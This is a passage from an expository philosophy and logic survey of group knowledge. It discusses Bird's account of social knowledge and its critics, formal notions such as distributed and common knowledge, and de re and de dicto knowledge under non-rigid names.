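Hiller and Randall defend Bird's conclusion but concede that access is not enough for group knowledge. In another of Lackey's cases, three Chicago police officers each know one thing. The first knows that a seven-year-old, Jimmy Smith, is missing. The second, a neighbour, knows that Jimmy was wearing a Frida Kahlo T-shirt that morning. The third has seen a boy of that age in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man in a park. Anyone who spoke to all three could work out that the boy in the park was probably Jimmy, but nobody has. Logicians use the term *distributed knowledge* for what follows from the members' combined information. Hiller and Randall agree with Lackey that the police department does not know who the boy probably is.

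They then change the story so that all officers must send their reports to a central computer, which combines them, turns on a light and prints the result. They argue that the department now does know, even before anyone reads the print-out. A clerk could hand it to the mayor unread, and the mayor would have learned from the department something that none of its officers knew. If the computer breaks down without anybody noticing, the officers' minds are exactly as before but the department does not know. A group can also know something that none of its members could access. The thousand members of an imaginary Pi Society each memorise a different thousand digits of pi and keep a list of their names in order. Hiller and Randall say that the society knows the first million digits, though no member could ever hold them all in mind. The society would lose this knowledge if the list burned.

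They conclude that a group knows something only if it has a structure designed to obtain that kind of information and the structure is working properly. This explains why a forgotten article and a forgotten police file may differ. Scientists create journals and indexes so that later researchers can find old results, whereas a police force that looks into its archive only now and then does not organise its work around it. A basketball team and a chess club with the same members would also know different things. Bird had already moved some way towards this. In his 2010 paper he wrote that what is essential is "the capacity of the knowledge to play a social role", and that accessibility is the main means to it. (Hiller and Randall do not follow him all the way on science. Whether a scientific community knows a particular theory may depend, they think, on a consensus among its present members.)

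Kallestrup also thinks organisation matters, but he draws the opposite conclusion about Dr N. He distinguishes a *structured group*, whose members fill connected roles and share aims, from a collection of people who merely have some feature in common. A research team is a structured group, but in his view an entire scientific community is not, because it has no shared goal. The community can therefore have at most aggregate knowledge.

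He also rejects Povich's comparison with memory. Someone who knows something without thinking about it has a *dispositional belief*, which she can bring to mind without weighing up the reasons again. Someone who would believe something if she came across it and considered it has only a *disposition to believe*. Professor O. had to find Dr N.'s article and see why it supported d, so science had only a disposition to believe d, which is not enough for knowledge. This seems right about Professor O. Bird could object that the argument again identifies the community's memory with that of one member, but he would then have to say what corresponds in a community to remembering something without effort.

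Kallestrup accepts that groups can know more than their members. He uses a case from Bird in which Dr X, a physicist, sets out to show that p, and Dr Y, a mathematician, sets out to prove that if p then q. They do not communicate. An assistant will publish a paper concluding that q, whose last step was written in advance, if and only if both results arrive. When they do, the team knows q, but neither Dr X nor Dr Y knows that the other has succeeded. Kallestrup holds that this knowledge still depends on the members, if one counts what they do and how they work together as well as what is in their minds. If the library burned down, the team would keep its knowledge, while the community would lose its supposed knowledge of d even though nobody had changed.

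The assistant is a weak point in this argument. Kallestrup says that what matters is that the assistant deliberately applies the rule of inference to the two results. But if the assistant understands what he is doing, he has surely come to know q, and if he belongs to the team, one of its members knows what the team knows. If he follows instructions without understanding them, a machine could do his job, and it is hard to see why Kallestrup should exclude Hiller and Randall's computer.

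His other main example is a jury. In a criminal trial, the police report, camera footage and eyewitnesses show that the defendant drove the van that hit the victim. All the jurors have also heard from a usually reliable source that he was at home. This is false, and the judge tells them to ignore it because it is hearsay. Kallestrup argues that the jury knows the defendant is guilty but the jurors do not, because as individuals they cannot disregard what they have heard. In a civil trial that admits the hearsay, neither the jury nor the jurors know. Lackey objects that courts exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine its source, a procedural reason that has no bearing on how good the evidence is. Kallestrup answers that a court can only operate under its own rules. That may be true of what a court can decide, but the same rule would have made the jury ignore the hearsay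 if it had been true, and it is hard to accept that a group can gain knowledge by ignoring relevant evidence.

### Do philosophers know anything as a community?

If social knowing depends on organisation, some fields may have it and others may not. In *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?*, Quentin Pharr (2025) asks whether his own discipline does. He adopts Bird's account without arguing for it, including the requirement that members depend heavily on each other through a division of labour. He then compares analytic philosophers with Bird's favourite example, the physicists who study semiconductors.

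The physicists do well. They publish in a few leading journals, which check their results against earlier experiments, and the results are used in computer chips and particle accelerators. Philosophers seem at first to have similar arrangements. They referee each other's papers, hold conferences and sometimes test their theories against the natural sciences, and computer scientists use logics that philosophers devised.

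But Pharr thinks that the two communities divide their labour differently. Most articles in the physics journals have between two and twenty authors, which suggests that the researchers direct their separate tasks towards a joint result. He calls this *convergent* interdependence. Most articles in the philosophy journals have one author. Philosophers rely on each other's work, but each uses it to produce work of their own, which Pharr calls *parallel* interdependence. He adds that physicists share a more standardised background for checking whether results are reproducible, and that they produce more collective results that other communities can use. He concludes that some specialist communities in philosophy ought to be organised well enough to know things socially but do not yet appear to be.

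The number of authors on a paper is a rather indirect measure of this. Bird's story works as well if Dr N. wrote the article alone, and mathematicians who publish alone still build on one another's theorems. The lack of a shared standard for checking results seems the more serious difference, because without one it is hard for a community to treat any answer as settled and use it. Bird's conditions also require sufficiently reliable methods of filtering out falsehoods. Other writers have questioned whether philosophers' methods are reliable enough, but Pharr leaves this question aside.

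## How is the knowledge of several agents added up?

Bird and his critics start from cases and ask whether the group really knows. Logicians usually start by assuming a full account of what each member knows, then work out from it what the group knows. They have four standard ways of doing this, which can give very different answers even for a group of two.

### Four definitions

K_a φ again means that a knows φ. For a group G:

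- *Someone knows* φ, written S_G φ, if K_a φ is true for at least one member a.
- *Everyone knows* φ, written E_G φ, if K_a φ is true for every member a.
- G has *distributed knowledge* of φ, written D_G φ, if φ is true in every world that all the members leave open. If R_a(w) is the set of worlds that a leaves open in world w, these are the worlds in the intersection of the sets R_a(w) for all a in G. A single member's information is enough to strike out a world.
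- G has *common knowledge* of φ, written C_G φ, if φ is true in every world at the end of a chain. A chain goes from the real world to a world that some member leaves open, from there to a world that some member would leave open if that one were real, and so on for any number of steps. This amounts to saying that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end.

They are ordered by strength:

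C_G φ ⇒ E_G φ ⇒ S_G φ ⇒ D_G φ ⇒ φ.

The more worlds φ has to be true in, the harder φ is to know. Common knowledge is the most demanding because chains include every world that any member leaves open. Distributed knowledge is the least demanding because the intersection excludes every world that any member has ruled out. Boddy (2014) points out in *Epistemic Issues and Group Knowledge* that "someone knows" and "everyone knows" are the simplest summative readings of group knowledge. "Most members know" lies between them.

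### The holder of account 17

Exactly one of two bank clients, Smith and Jones, holds account 17, and exactly one of them launders money. This gives four possible worlds, SS, SJ, JS and JJ, where the first letter stands for the holder and the second for the launderer. In fact Smith is both, so SS is the real world.

Two offices are investigating. Office 1 has traced payments and can tell only whether the account holder is the launderer. Office 2 has the account-opening file and can tell only who the holder is. Each knows what kind of information the other has.

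For all Office 1 knows, the actual world is SS or JJ. The holder of account 17 launders money in both worlds, so Office 1 knows de dicto that the holder launders money. With H(x) for "x holds account 17" and L(x) for "x launders money", K_1 ∃x(H(x) ∧ L(x)) is true. But ∃x K_1 L(x) is false, because there is nobody whom Office 1 knows to launder money. Smith is innocent in JJ, and Jones is innocent in SS.

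Office 2 leaves open SS and SJ. It knows of Smith that she holds the account, but it can't tell whether she or Jones launders money, so ∃x K_2 L(x) is also false.

The only world that both offices leave open is SS, where Smith launders money. The offices therefore have distributed knowledge of Smith that she launders money, so ∃x D_G L(x) is true, although neither office alone knows of anyone that they launder money.

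Common knowledge, by contrast, includes only what is true in all four worlds, because chains of possibilities that the offices leave open lead from SS to every world. From SS, Office 1 leaves open JJ and Office 2 leaves open SJ. If JJ were the actual world, Office 2 would know that Jones was the holder and would leave open JS.

| | Someone knows | Everyone knows | Distributed knowledge | Common knowledge |
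|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two clients launders money | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It is not Jones who holds the account and Smith who launders money | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The holder of account 17 launders money | yes | no | yes | no |
| Smith launders money | no | no | yes | no |

The second row rules out JS. Office 1 can rule it out because it knows that the holder and the launderer are the same person, and Office 2 can because it knows that the holder is Smith. But Office 1 cannot tell whether Office 2 has ruled out JS, because Office 2 would not have done so in JJ.

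Pooling turns de dicto into de re knowledge here because Office 1 knows that whoever fits one description also fits another, and Office 2 knows who fits the first. This is Hintikka's rule for exportation applied to a pair. In general, striking out worlds can only make de re knowledge easier, since the same person has to fit in fewer of them. Pooling doesn't always get that far, though. If Office 2 knew only that the launderer was left-handed, the offices could work out that the holder was left-handed, but they would still not know who it was. (The formula ∃x D_G L(x) takes for granted that both offices can keep track of Smith from world to world.)

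Office 1 also knows that there is someone whom Office 2 knows to be the holder. Office 1 doesn't know who that person is, but it knows to ask Office 2.

### What distributed knowledge leaves out

The definition does not guarantee that members can learn what the group knows by asking one another. Boddy reports that van der Hoek and colleagues (1999) doubted whether group knowledge is of any use if the members cannot turn it into explicit knowledge by combining what they know, probably by communicating. Logicians call the requirement that members can do this the *principle of full communication*.

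Distributed knowledge can fail to meet it. Suppose secrecy rules forbid both offices to mention account 17 and let them discuss only who launders money and what each of them knows about that. Neither office knows in any of the four worlds who the launderer is, and they have common knowledge of this from the start. Since neither can say who launders money, they can't rule out any of the worlds by talking. Yet the intersection still contains only SS, so by definition they have distributed knowledge that Smith launders money.

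The members may also fail to draw the conclusion. In this logic everyone knows all the consequences of what they know, so mathematicians who know some axioms know every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody will ever prove. This assumption affects all four notions, but it matters most for distributed knowledge, which is interesting only because of the conclusions that nobody has drawn yet.

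Any set of people has distributed knowledge. Boddy gives the example of the people who happen to be in New York City. They know a great deal between them, but most philosophers would hesitate to call them a group that knows things.

Habgood-Coote, in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, tries to exclude such cases by appealing to action. On his account, a group knows the answer to a question if its members know parts of the answer that add up to the whole, and the whole is available for the group to act on. He offers this as a sufficient condition and leaves open whether it is necessary. In one of his examples, a rowing club gives a party and posts one member in each room. The members remember everyone they met, but no room had all the guests in it. He holds that the club knows who came even before the members compare lists, although none of them does. He notes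 that the combined lists name every guest, but that until the members compare them, nobody knows of any list that it is complete. He thinks the ordinary sense of "knows who came" does not require such knowledge.

He argues for the condition about action with the example of a string quartet preparing to play a piece by Mozart from memory. The viola player and the cellist know their parts. The first violinist has learnt both violin parts, but the second violinist has learnt neither, and no one can play both at once. The members together know every part, but the quartet does not know how to play the piece on stage. It might know how to record it, since the first violinist could record the two parts separately. The same condition implies that NASA does not know that one of its engineers left her keys in the fridge. This is distributed knowledge at NASA, because someone there knows it, but NASA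 is not set up to act on it.

In the case of the two offices, the knowledge needed depends on the action. The bank can freeze account 17 on Office 1's information alone, because freezing an account does not require knowing whose it is. To arrest the launderer, the police need to know that it is Smith. If nothing connects the two offices, then under Habgood-Coote's condition the bank can act on the de dicto knowledge, but the de re knowledge is not available to anyone. This seems right, and it cannot be derived from the intersection alone.

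### Only answers to shared questions

People who talk freely may still not take in what they hear. Boddy therefore restricts group knowledge to the questions the members share, and calls the result *collective knowledge*. In her theory, an agent's questions are the distinctions the agent draws between possible worlds, whether or not the agent has found the answers. An agent who draws no distinction between two worlds can't learn anything that would separate them.

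Let Q_a φ mean that the true answers to agent a's questions entail φ. Then a can learn φ from the group G if its members have distributed knowledge of Q_a φ, written D_G Q_a φ. For φ to be collective knowledge, each member must be able to learn φ from the group, each must be able to learn that each can learn it, and so on without end. Boddy adds that the members must take an interest in each other's knowledge and questions, which excludes the crowd in New York.

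Baltag, Boddy and Smets, in *Group Knowledge in Interrogative Epistemology* (2018), develop the idea under the name "potential group knowledge" and drop most of the conditions on members' interests. They illustrate it with a hiring committee. The candidates' scores are:

| | References | Philosophy | Logic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Mary | 6 | 8 | 10 | 24 |

Alan, a philosopher, knows John's and Mary's scores for references and philosophy. Betty, a logician, knows their scores for references and logic. Alan and Betty have distributed knowledge that Mary has the higher total. But suppose Alan does not consider logic relevant to the job, and Betty does not consider philosophy relevant. Each then ignores what the other reports, and they can agree only that John has better references, which was common knowledge before they met. So John may well get the job.

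Baltag and colleagues prove that potential group knowledge always lies between common and distributed knowledge. It equals distributed knowledge if every member is interested in everything the others know, and common knowledge if nobody has an open question that the others can answer. For simple facts, it is exactly what would become common knowledge if the members told each other everything and each took in only what bore on her own questions. Baltag and colleagues think common knowledge underestimates what a group can know because it leaves out what members could still tell each other, while distributed knowledge overestimates it because it includes what they would not take in.

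The theory seems too strict when applied to account 17. If each office cares only about the question it has already answered, they learn nothing from each other, and all four worlds remain open for the group. If both want to know who launders money, the group can learn that it is Smith. If only Office 1 wants to know, it learns from their talk that Smith launders money, but Office 2 takes in nothing new, so the only new common knowledge is that Smith holds the account. By this measure the pair cannot come to know that Smith launders money, even though Office 1 could now have her arrested. Common knowledge is the right goal when the members have to act together, but often it is enough for the right member to know.

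The claim that people never learn what they did not ask about is also open to doubt. Boddy plausibly argues that someone who cannot tell a tubenose from other features of birds cannot know that petrels are tubenosed. But Alan could understand that Mary is the better logician, and if Betty told him so, he would presumably know it and give it no weight. Long before Alfred Wegener, geographers noticed that the coasts on either side of the Atlantic fit together. Baltag and colleagues claim that these geographers did not really know this, because it answered no scientific question of the day. It seems more natural to say that the geographers knew it and saw no significance in it. The theory works better as an account of what information people will use than of what they can know.

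### Which group knows more?

In *Comparing Knowledge*, Baltag and Smets (2025) present a logic for comparing the distributed knowledge of groups. They write A ⪯ B for "A knows at least as much as B", which is true if B leaves open every world that A leaves open. The sign points this way because the group that knows more has fewer open worlds.

Each of the two offices has ruled out a world that the other leaves open, so neither knows at least as much as the other. Suppose the bank now announces to the two offices that Jones is not both the holder and the launderer. This removes JJ and leaves Office 1 with only SS, so without any help from Office 2 it knows of Smith that she launders money. Office 2 still leaves open SS and SJ. Office 1 now knows strictly more than Office 2 and knows that it does. But Office 2 does not know that Office 1 knows more, because in SJ Office 1 would leave open SJ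 and JS, and neither office would know at least as much as the other.

Baltag and Smets prove that this holds generally for agents who always know what they don't know. A group that knows at least as much as another knows that it does, but the other group need not know it, as when someone's data have been hacked. If an agent does find out that another knows everything she knows, this immediately becomes common knowledge between the two.

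Real people often think they know something when they don't. Baltag and Smets show that if agents are not assumed to know their own ignorance, the better-informed group may not realise that it is better informed. They grant that it is rather unrealistic to expect experts always to realise this, so the weaker logic, which drops the assumption, seems to describe actual committees better.

They call a subgroup an *epistemic free-rider* if the rest of the group already knows everything it knows. Office 2 is one after the bank's announcement. Whether a subgroup is a free-rider depends on who else is in the group. In their main example, a box contains a penny and a quarter. Alice learns which way up the penny lies, Bob learns the same about the quarter, and Charles learns whether the two coins match. Any two of them can together work out how both coins lie, so the third adds nothing. The group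 would lose no knowledge if any one of them left, but it would if two did.

The comparison covers everything the groups know, so if one group of experts knew everything another did except one member's birthday, it would not count as knowing at least as much. Baltag and Smets acknowledge that comparing groups on a particular topic would be more realistic, and say they are working on this.

### Pooled knowledge and Bird's library

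Dr N.'s forgotten result meets Bird's accessibility condition as long as the article is in the library, but it is not distributed knowledge. No scientist's information rules out the worlds in which the result is false, and neither does intersecting the sets of worlds the scientists leave open. Restricting the account to shared questions does not help, since collective knowledge also depends only on the members' minds. Bird's claim goes much further than that of Baltag and colleagues, who call their notion non-summative because working it out requires knowing the members' questions as well as their knowledge.

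So a community can have social knowledge in Bird's sense without having distributed knowledge. The reverse is also possible, as with the police officers and the missing boy.

Accessibility means something different in the two traditions. Bird requires that a scientist be able to find the result, perhaps in a book by someone long dead, while Boddy requires that a member be able to learn it from what the other members know. Boddy wrote in 2014 that she had not come across any definition of group knowledge that did not require accessibility to members. Hiller and Randall's later account, with its Pi Society, does not require it.

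A logician could try to accommodate the case of Dr N. by counting the library as a member of the group. The agents in these models need not be people, and computer scientists use the same formulas for sensors and wires. The worlds possible for the library would be all those compatible with what is printed in it, and Dr N.'s result would be distributed knowledge among the scientists and the library.

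One difficulty is that libraries contain mistakes. The definitions assume that each member's information is true, so one false article would rule out the real world. We would have to count only the library's true contents, or rely on something like Bird's requirement that a community have mechanisms for filtering out falsehoods. The other difficulty is deciding what to include. If the recluse Dr Q. had left a notebook in her attic, we could add it to the group too, and her discovery would also become distributed knowledge. The formula works for any specified set of members. Bird's conditions about outputs, mechanisms and use are an attempt to explain why the library belongs to science and the notebook does not.

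## What changes when agents do not know who the others are?

The calculation about account 17 assumed that everyone knew which office was Office 1 and which was Office 2. The standard logic of knowledge always makes this kind of assumption. It gives each agent a label, and every agent knows whom each label stands for. This assumption suits two offices of one bank, but not witnesses to a crime, strangers on a message board or machines on a network.

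*When Names Are Not Commonly Known* (Wang and Seligman, 2018) opens with an example in which Bob murders Adam and runs away. A passer-by, Charles, sees it all and can later identify both men to the police, but he doesn't know their names. Dave hears the story on the local news. He can tell you that Bob killed Adam, but he couldn't pick either man out of a line-up. In a sense both Charles and Dave know that Bob killed Adam, yet if you asked Charles "Did Bob kill Adam?", he might say that he didn't know.

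Let M(b, a) stand for "Bob killed Adam". Standard logic can report what the two men know in only one way, as K_c M(b, a) for Charles and K_d M(b, a) for Dave. It also treats names as rigid, so "Bob" picks out the same man in every world. In every world Charles considers possible, this man killed that man. M(b, a) is therefore true in all those worlds, and the logic counts Charles as knowing that Bob killed Adam, even though he couldn't answer if asked whether Bob did it. The logic also treats what Dave learnt from the news as knowledge about a particular person, so it can't explain why he couldn't pick Bob out of a line-up.

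The remedy is to let a name refer to different people in different worlds. In Charles's open worlds, the same man always kills the same victim, but who is named "Bob" and who is named "Adam" varies. In Dave's, someone named Bob always kills someone named Adam, but the men with those names vary. The formula K_c M(b, a) is now false, as it should be. But Charles still knows something about Bob and Adam, and the language needs a way to express it.

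### Knowers as variables

In standard logic, the subscript of K is a fixed label. In *term-modal logic* it is a term, which means either a name or a variable, so one can say "someone knows" with an ordinary quantifier. Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig (2019), in *Dynamic Term-Modal Logic for Epistemic Social Network Dynamics (Extended Version)*, use it to describe social networks. They write N(x, y) for "y is a neighbour of x in the network", where a neighbour might be a friend, a contact or a subordinate. Two formulas then separate two things that a member, a, may know:

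K_a ∃x N(a, x)

∃x K_a N(a, x)

The first formula means that a knows she has a neighbour, and the second means that there is someone she knows to be her neighbour. A user who sees that her account has one follower, with a hidden profile, has only the first kind of knowledge. Because the knower can be a variable, the language can also express that everyone knows all their neighbours, ∀x∀y(N(x, y) → K_x N(x, y)), which is false of many networks.

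In one of their examples, two thieves hide in a building with hostages and use the code names Tokyo and Berlin. The thieves and hostages know whom the names refer to, but the police officer outside does not. In one of the officer's open worlds "Tokyo" refers to one thief, and in another it refers to his accomplice. By Hintikka's test, the officer does not know who Tokyo is.

Another example combines both kinds of knowledge. A company's server has failed after two employees, b and c, tampered with it, and nobody knows whether b, c or neither of them made a mistake. The boss, a, sends for the log, which might show that nobody made a mistake, that b did, that c did, or only that somebody did. It shows that c did. The boss first tells the employees that she knows somebody made a mistake. They can't conclude that she knows who it was, since the log might not have identified anyone. She then adds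 that there is someone she knows to have made a mistake. With F(x) for "x made a mistake", employee b now knows that ∃x K_a F(x), but ∃x K_b F(x) is still false. So b has de dicto knowledge of the boss's de re knowledge.

### Fixing the bearer first

With quantifiers, we can say that Charles knows *someone* to be the killer. To say that he knows this about Bob, Wang and Seligman add an *assignment operator*, which they take from the logic of computer programs. To evaluate the formula [x := b]φ, we let x stand for whoever bears the name b in the current world and then evaluate φ. x still refers to that person in other worlds, whatever name he has there.

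Where the operator stands makes all the difference. K_c P(b) says that in each of c's open worlds, the bearer of the name b in that world is P. By contrast, [x := b]K_c P(x) finds the bearer in the actual world first, and then says that this person is P in all of c's open worlds. What Charles knows is

[x := b][y := a](K_c M(x, y) ∧ ¬K_c(x = b ∧ y = a)).

He knows of Bob and Adam that one killed the other, but does not know that these are their names. (Wang and Seligman's text has b and a the other way round in the last part, which looks like a slip.) What Dave knows is

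K_d M(b, a) ∧ ¬[x := b]K_d(x = b) ∧ ¬[x := a]K_d(x = a).

He knows that a man named Bob killed a man named Adam, but he doesn't know who Bob is or who Adam is.

When one agent's knowledge is about another's, more readings appear. Adam Grove imagined a broken robot, a, that has called for help and needs to find out whether the maintenance robot, b, has heard. It needs to know that b knows that a needs help. With H for "needs help", Wang and Seligman give four readings:

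- K_a K_b H(a): a knows that whichever robot is named b knows that whichever robot is named a needs help.
- [x := a]K_a K_b H(x): a knows that whichever robot is named b knows that this very robot, the broken one, needs help.
- [y := b]K_a K_y H(a): a knows of the maintenance robot that it knows that whichever robot is named a needs help.
- [x := a][y := b]K_a K_y H(x): a knows of the maintenance robot that it knows that this very robot needs help.

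If the maintenance robot does not know which robot is named a, it does not know whom to help. If the broken robot does not know that b is the maintenance robot's name, it can't be confident that the right machine has heard. Only the fourth reading avoids both problems. Even then, the maintenance robot has to know where to go, and "knowing which robot it is" may not include that, as Aloni's card example shows.

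With non-rigid names, a principle of standard epistemic logic fails, that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Suppose the youngest juror knows the verdict but does not know that she is the youngest. Then she may not know that the youngest juror knows the verdict. The principle K_n φ → K_n K_n φ therefore fails for a non-rigid name n, though it still holds when a variable replaces n. The principle that K_n φ implies φ holds in both cases.

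In *De Re Updates*, Cohen, Tang and Wang (2021) use the same operator to describe how people come to know such things. They start with a model with two objects and two names, a and b. The name a refers to the first object in one world and the second object in the other, and in each world only the object named a is P. An agent who can't tell the worlds apart knows that a is P, but there is no object she knows to be P. No sentence about P that uses only these names is true in one world and false in the other, so she can't find out which object is P from more such sentences and has to learn which object a is.

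They therefore distinguish *announcing that* from *announcing what*. Someone who hears that Bob knows the password learns a proposition, while someone who hears the password itself learns what "the password" refers to. To describe the second kind of message, ordinary announcements would need a separate formula for each possible password, and there may be infinitely many. With the assignment operator, one formula is enough: let x be the actual password, then announce that x is the password. The method also covers partly public messages, such as when a colleague learns the passwords of two accounts while an onlooker remains unsure which belongs to which.

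All this makes the logic harder to compute with. A logic is *decidable* if some procedure can determine whether any given formula is valid. Barteld Kooi had earlier combined assignments with full term-modal logic, and Wang and Seligman note that no procedure can even list all the valid formulas of that system. Wang and Seligman left out quantifiers and conjectured that the resulting logic was decidable for the standard kind of knowledge. Cohen and colleagues later reported that a still simpler version, in which the knowers are fixed labels again, is undecidable.

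### Sentences that are true of agents

In 1968, Arthur Prior proposed a different approach, which he called *egocentric logic*. Its formulas state properties of agents, whereas a formula of ordinary modal logic is true or false of a world. "Is a logician" is therefore a complete formula, true of some agents and false of others. Such formulas need no variables, because the agent is always understood.

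*De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting* (Naumov and Ovchinnikova, 2023) describes how Jeremy Seligman, Fenrong Liu and Patrick Girard applied the idea to social networks. Their operator F means "all my friends", so F(is a logician) is true of an agent if all her friends are logicians, and FF(is a logician) is true if all her friends' friends are.

To add knowledge, one evaluates formulas at a pair of a world and an agent, as Grove and Joseph Halpern did in the early 1990s. Kφ is true of agent a in world w if φ is true of a in every world that a considers possible in w, so K expresses what agents know about themselves. The order of K and F matters. KF(is an adult) is true of a user who knows that all her friends on a site are adults, perhaps because the site checks everyone's age. She need not know who her friends are, and they may be different people in different worlds she considers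 possible. FK(is an adult) is true of her if each of her friends knows that he or she is an adult.

### The bearer of a name and the name itself

Naumov and Ovchinnikova add names to this setting. Let e_w(n) be the agent who bears the name n in world w. They define one operator for knowledge about the bearer and one for knowledge about the name:

- R_n φ is true of a in w if φ is true of e_w(n) in every world u that a cannot tell apart from w.
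- D_n φ is true of a in w if φ is true of e_u(n) in every world u that a cannot tell apart from w.

The clauses differ only in the world where the name is looked up. R_n (de re) uses the name's bearer in the actual world w for all the open worlds, while D_n (de dicto) uses whoever bears the name in each open world u. If φ is "is a killer", R_Bob φ is true of Charles and D_Bob φ is true of Dave.

In one example, four girls with different hairstyles each have one of the names Ann, Lia, Mya and Zoe. The girl named Mya can't tell world w from world u. To make the contrast sharp, suppose that the only logicians in these worlds are those marked in the table.

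| | World w | World u |
|---|---|---|
| Girl with one long braid | Ann, logician | Zoe, logician |
| Girl with a fringe | Lia, logician | Ann |
| Girl with two braids | Zoe | Lia, logician |
| Fourth girl | Mya | Mya |

Let w be the actual world. Whoever is named Lia is a logician in both worlds, so D_Lia(is a logician) is true of Mya. R_Lia(is a logician) is false of Mya, because the girl named Lia in w is the one with the fringe, and that girl is not a logician in u. The girl named Ann in w is the one with the long braid, who is a logician in both worlds, so R_Ann(is a logician) is true of Mya. D_Ann(is a logician) is false of Mya, because the girl named Ann in u is the one with the fringe.

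So neither kind of knowledge implies the other. This is consistent with the earlier result that ∃x K_a P(x) implies K_a ∃x P(x) when the same people exist in all the worlds, because neither of those formulas requires the person who is P to have a particular name. If one girl is a logician in every open world, then every open world contains a logician, whatever her name is there. D_n also requires the logician to be the one named n in every open world. Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig remark that de re statements are in general stronger than de dicto ones. This is true of the order of ∃x and K, but not of what Charles and Dave know, since each can tell the police something that the other can't. R_n and D_n are equivalent if the agent knows who n is, because then n names the same person in all her open worlds.

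One can also mix the operators. In u, the girl with the long braid is named Zoe, while in another world, v, the girl with two braids is. In both worlds, Mya knows of the girl named Zoe that she is a logician. The girl with the fringe can't tell u from v, so D_Mya R_Zoe(is a logician) is true of her. She knows that there is a particular girl, Zoe, whom Mya knows to be a logician, but not which girl that is.

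Does a logic need both operators? To answer this, Naumov and Ovchinnikova introduce a third, @_n, which involves no knowledge. The formula @_n φ is true of any agent in w if φ is true of e_w(n). It switches the subject of the sentence to whoever bears the name n in the current world. They prove that, for any names m and n,

D_n φ is equivalent to R_m @_n φ.

The result follows directly from the definitions. R_m @_n φ is true of a in w if @_n φ is true of e_w(m) in every open world u. But the truth of @_n φ doesn't depend on the individual at which it is evaluated, so the choice of m makes no difference, and the condition is that φ is true of e_u(n) in every open world u, which is the clause for D_n.

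The equivalence assumes that a name refers to the same person whoever uses it, but the reference of "my best friend" or "my mother" depends on the user. With such names, R_m first moves to the bearer of m, so @_n picks out that person's best friend instead of the knower's. D_n is then no longer definable from R and @. Adding the name "self", which refers to whoever uses it, restores the definition because R_self stays with the original knower.

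There is no definition in the other direction. The proof uses a model with two agents and two worlds, which we can illustrate with two colleagues, a and b, who share the night shifts. Tonight's porter gets a bonus. Colleague a is the porter in world w, and colleague b is the porter in world u. Only b has read the rota, so b can tell w from u and a cannot. Let p be "gets a bonus" and n be "the porter". Both colleagues know that the porter gets a bonus, whoever that is, so D_n p and @_n p are true of both colleagues in both worlds. If we replace p with "not p", both formulas are false of both colleagues in both worlds. In this model, any formula built from p using "not", "or", D_n and @_n is equivalent to p, to not p, to a formula that is always true or to one that is always false.

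R_n p is none of these. It is true of b in both worlds, since b knows of the actual porter that he gets a bonus, and false of a in both. So no formula without R can replace it. Nor can D_n be defined from R alone. The result applies to a language without variables; with variables, [x := n]K_a P(x) expresses de re knowledge directly. But the result does show that what agents know under a name, together with who fits the name in each world, does not determine what they know about its bearer.

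The clause for R_n has two limitations that matter for the philosophical cases. First, it depends only on who the bearer of n is, so if "the man in the brown hat" and "the man seen at the beach" are both Ortcutt, Ralph must know exactly the same things of each. Wang and Seligman mention that *counterpart semantics* can handle someone who mistakes one person for two, because it lets one person have several stand-ins in another world. Second, if the bearer of n is the knower himself, R_n φ and Kφ have the same truth conditions. In this logic, anyone who knows of a certain shopper, who is in fact himself, that he is making a mess also knows that he himself is making a mess. Perry in the supermarket knew the first before he realised the second.

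### Knowing who by name and by sight

In Epstein, Naumov and Tao's *An Egocentric Logic of De Dicto and De Re Knowing Who*, an agent knows de dicto who is φ if there is a name whose bearer is φ in every world compatible with what she knows. She knows de re who is φ if there is a person who is φ in every such world. The paper's example is a double blind date where two women know that the men are Bob and Doug, but not which is which. One man has dark eyes and the other has light eyes, and it turns out that one of them has his birthday today.

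As far as the first woman knows, either the dark-eyed man is Bob and it is his birthday, or he is Doug and it is not. It is Bob's birthday in both cases, so she knows that Bob has the birthday but not which man he is. The second woman has worked out that the light-eyed man has the birthday, but not whether he is Bob or Doug. If they compared notes, they would know that the light-eyed man is Bob and that it is his birthday. As with the two offices, the women have distributed knowledge of something neither knows alone.

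Suppose that in the party game Mafia, one of three players is secretly the mafia and has chosen a victim. Another player doesn't know who the victim is, but he knows that the mafia does. He therefore knows de dicto who has de re knowledge of the victim, but he doesn't know de re who that is, because he doesn't know which player is the mafia.

The only names in this model are "mafia" and "non-mafia". If one added "the victim", every player would know de dicto who the victim is, because the victim is the victim in every world. This is the shortest-spy problem again, and the model avoids it only through its choice of names. Epstein and colleagues do not say which descriptions can count as names, so the logic depends on context to choose them, as Aloni's covers do.

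Their models, which they adapt from Grove and Halpern, are otherwise very liberal. Different people can use the same name for different people, and one name can have several bearers. Knowing that "a locksmith" can open the door then means knowing that any locksmith can. Every name must have at least one bearer, so nobody can know that Santa Claus is the one with the birthday. Agents can also be missing from some worlds, which leaves room for someone who does not know that another agent exists. (*An* *Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (2025) interprets awareness as knowledge of existence, which can again be de re or de dicto.)

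### Groups with unknown members

A name can also refer to a group without anyone knowing who belongs to it. *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names* (Bílková, Christoff and Roy, 2021) develops Grove and Halpern's logic for names of groups, such as "the trolls" or "Trump supporters", whose members may differ from world to world. S_n φ means that someone in the group named n knows φ, and E_n φ means that everyone in it does.

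In their example, agent a can tell only whether Trump was impeached, and agent b can tell only whether he lost the election.

| World | Impeached | Lost the election | Trump supporters | Trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | yes | yes | a and b | nobody |
| v | yes | no | a | b |
| u | no | yes | b | b |
| s | no | no | nobody | a and b |

Agent a can't tell w from v, or u from s. Agent b can't tell w from u, or v from s. In w, a knows that she is a supporter, but she doesn't know whether b is a supporter or a troll. Agent b doesn't know whether he himself is a troll, since he is a troll in u but not in w.

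In u, some troll knows that Trump lost, because b is a troll and knows it. But no troll knows that some troll knows this, since b thinks he may be in w, where there are no trolls. In w, all trolls know that Trump was impeached and all trolls know that he was not, because there are no trolls there, so the fact that everyone in a group knows something no longer guarantees that it is true.

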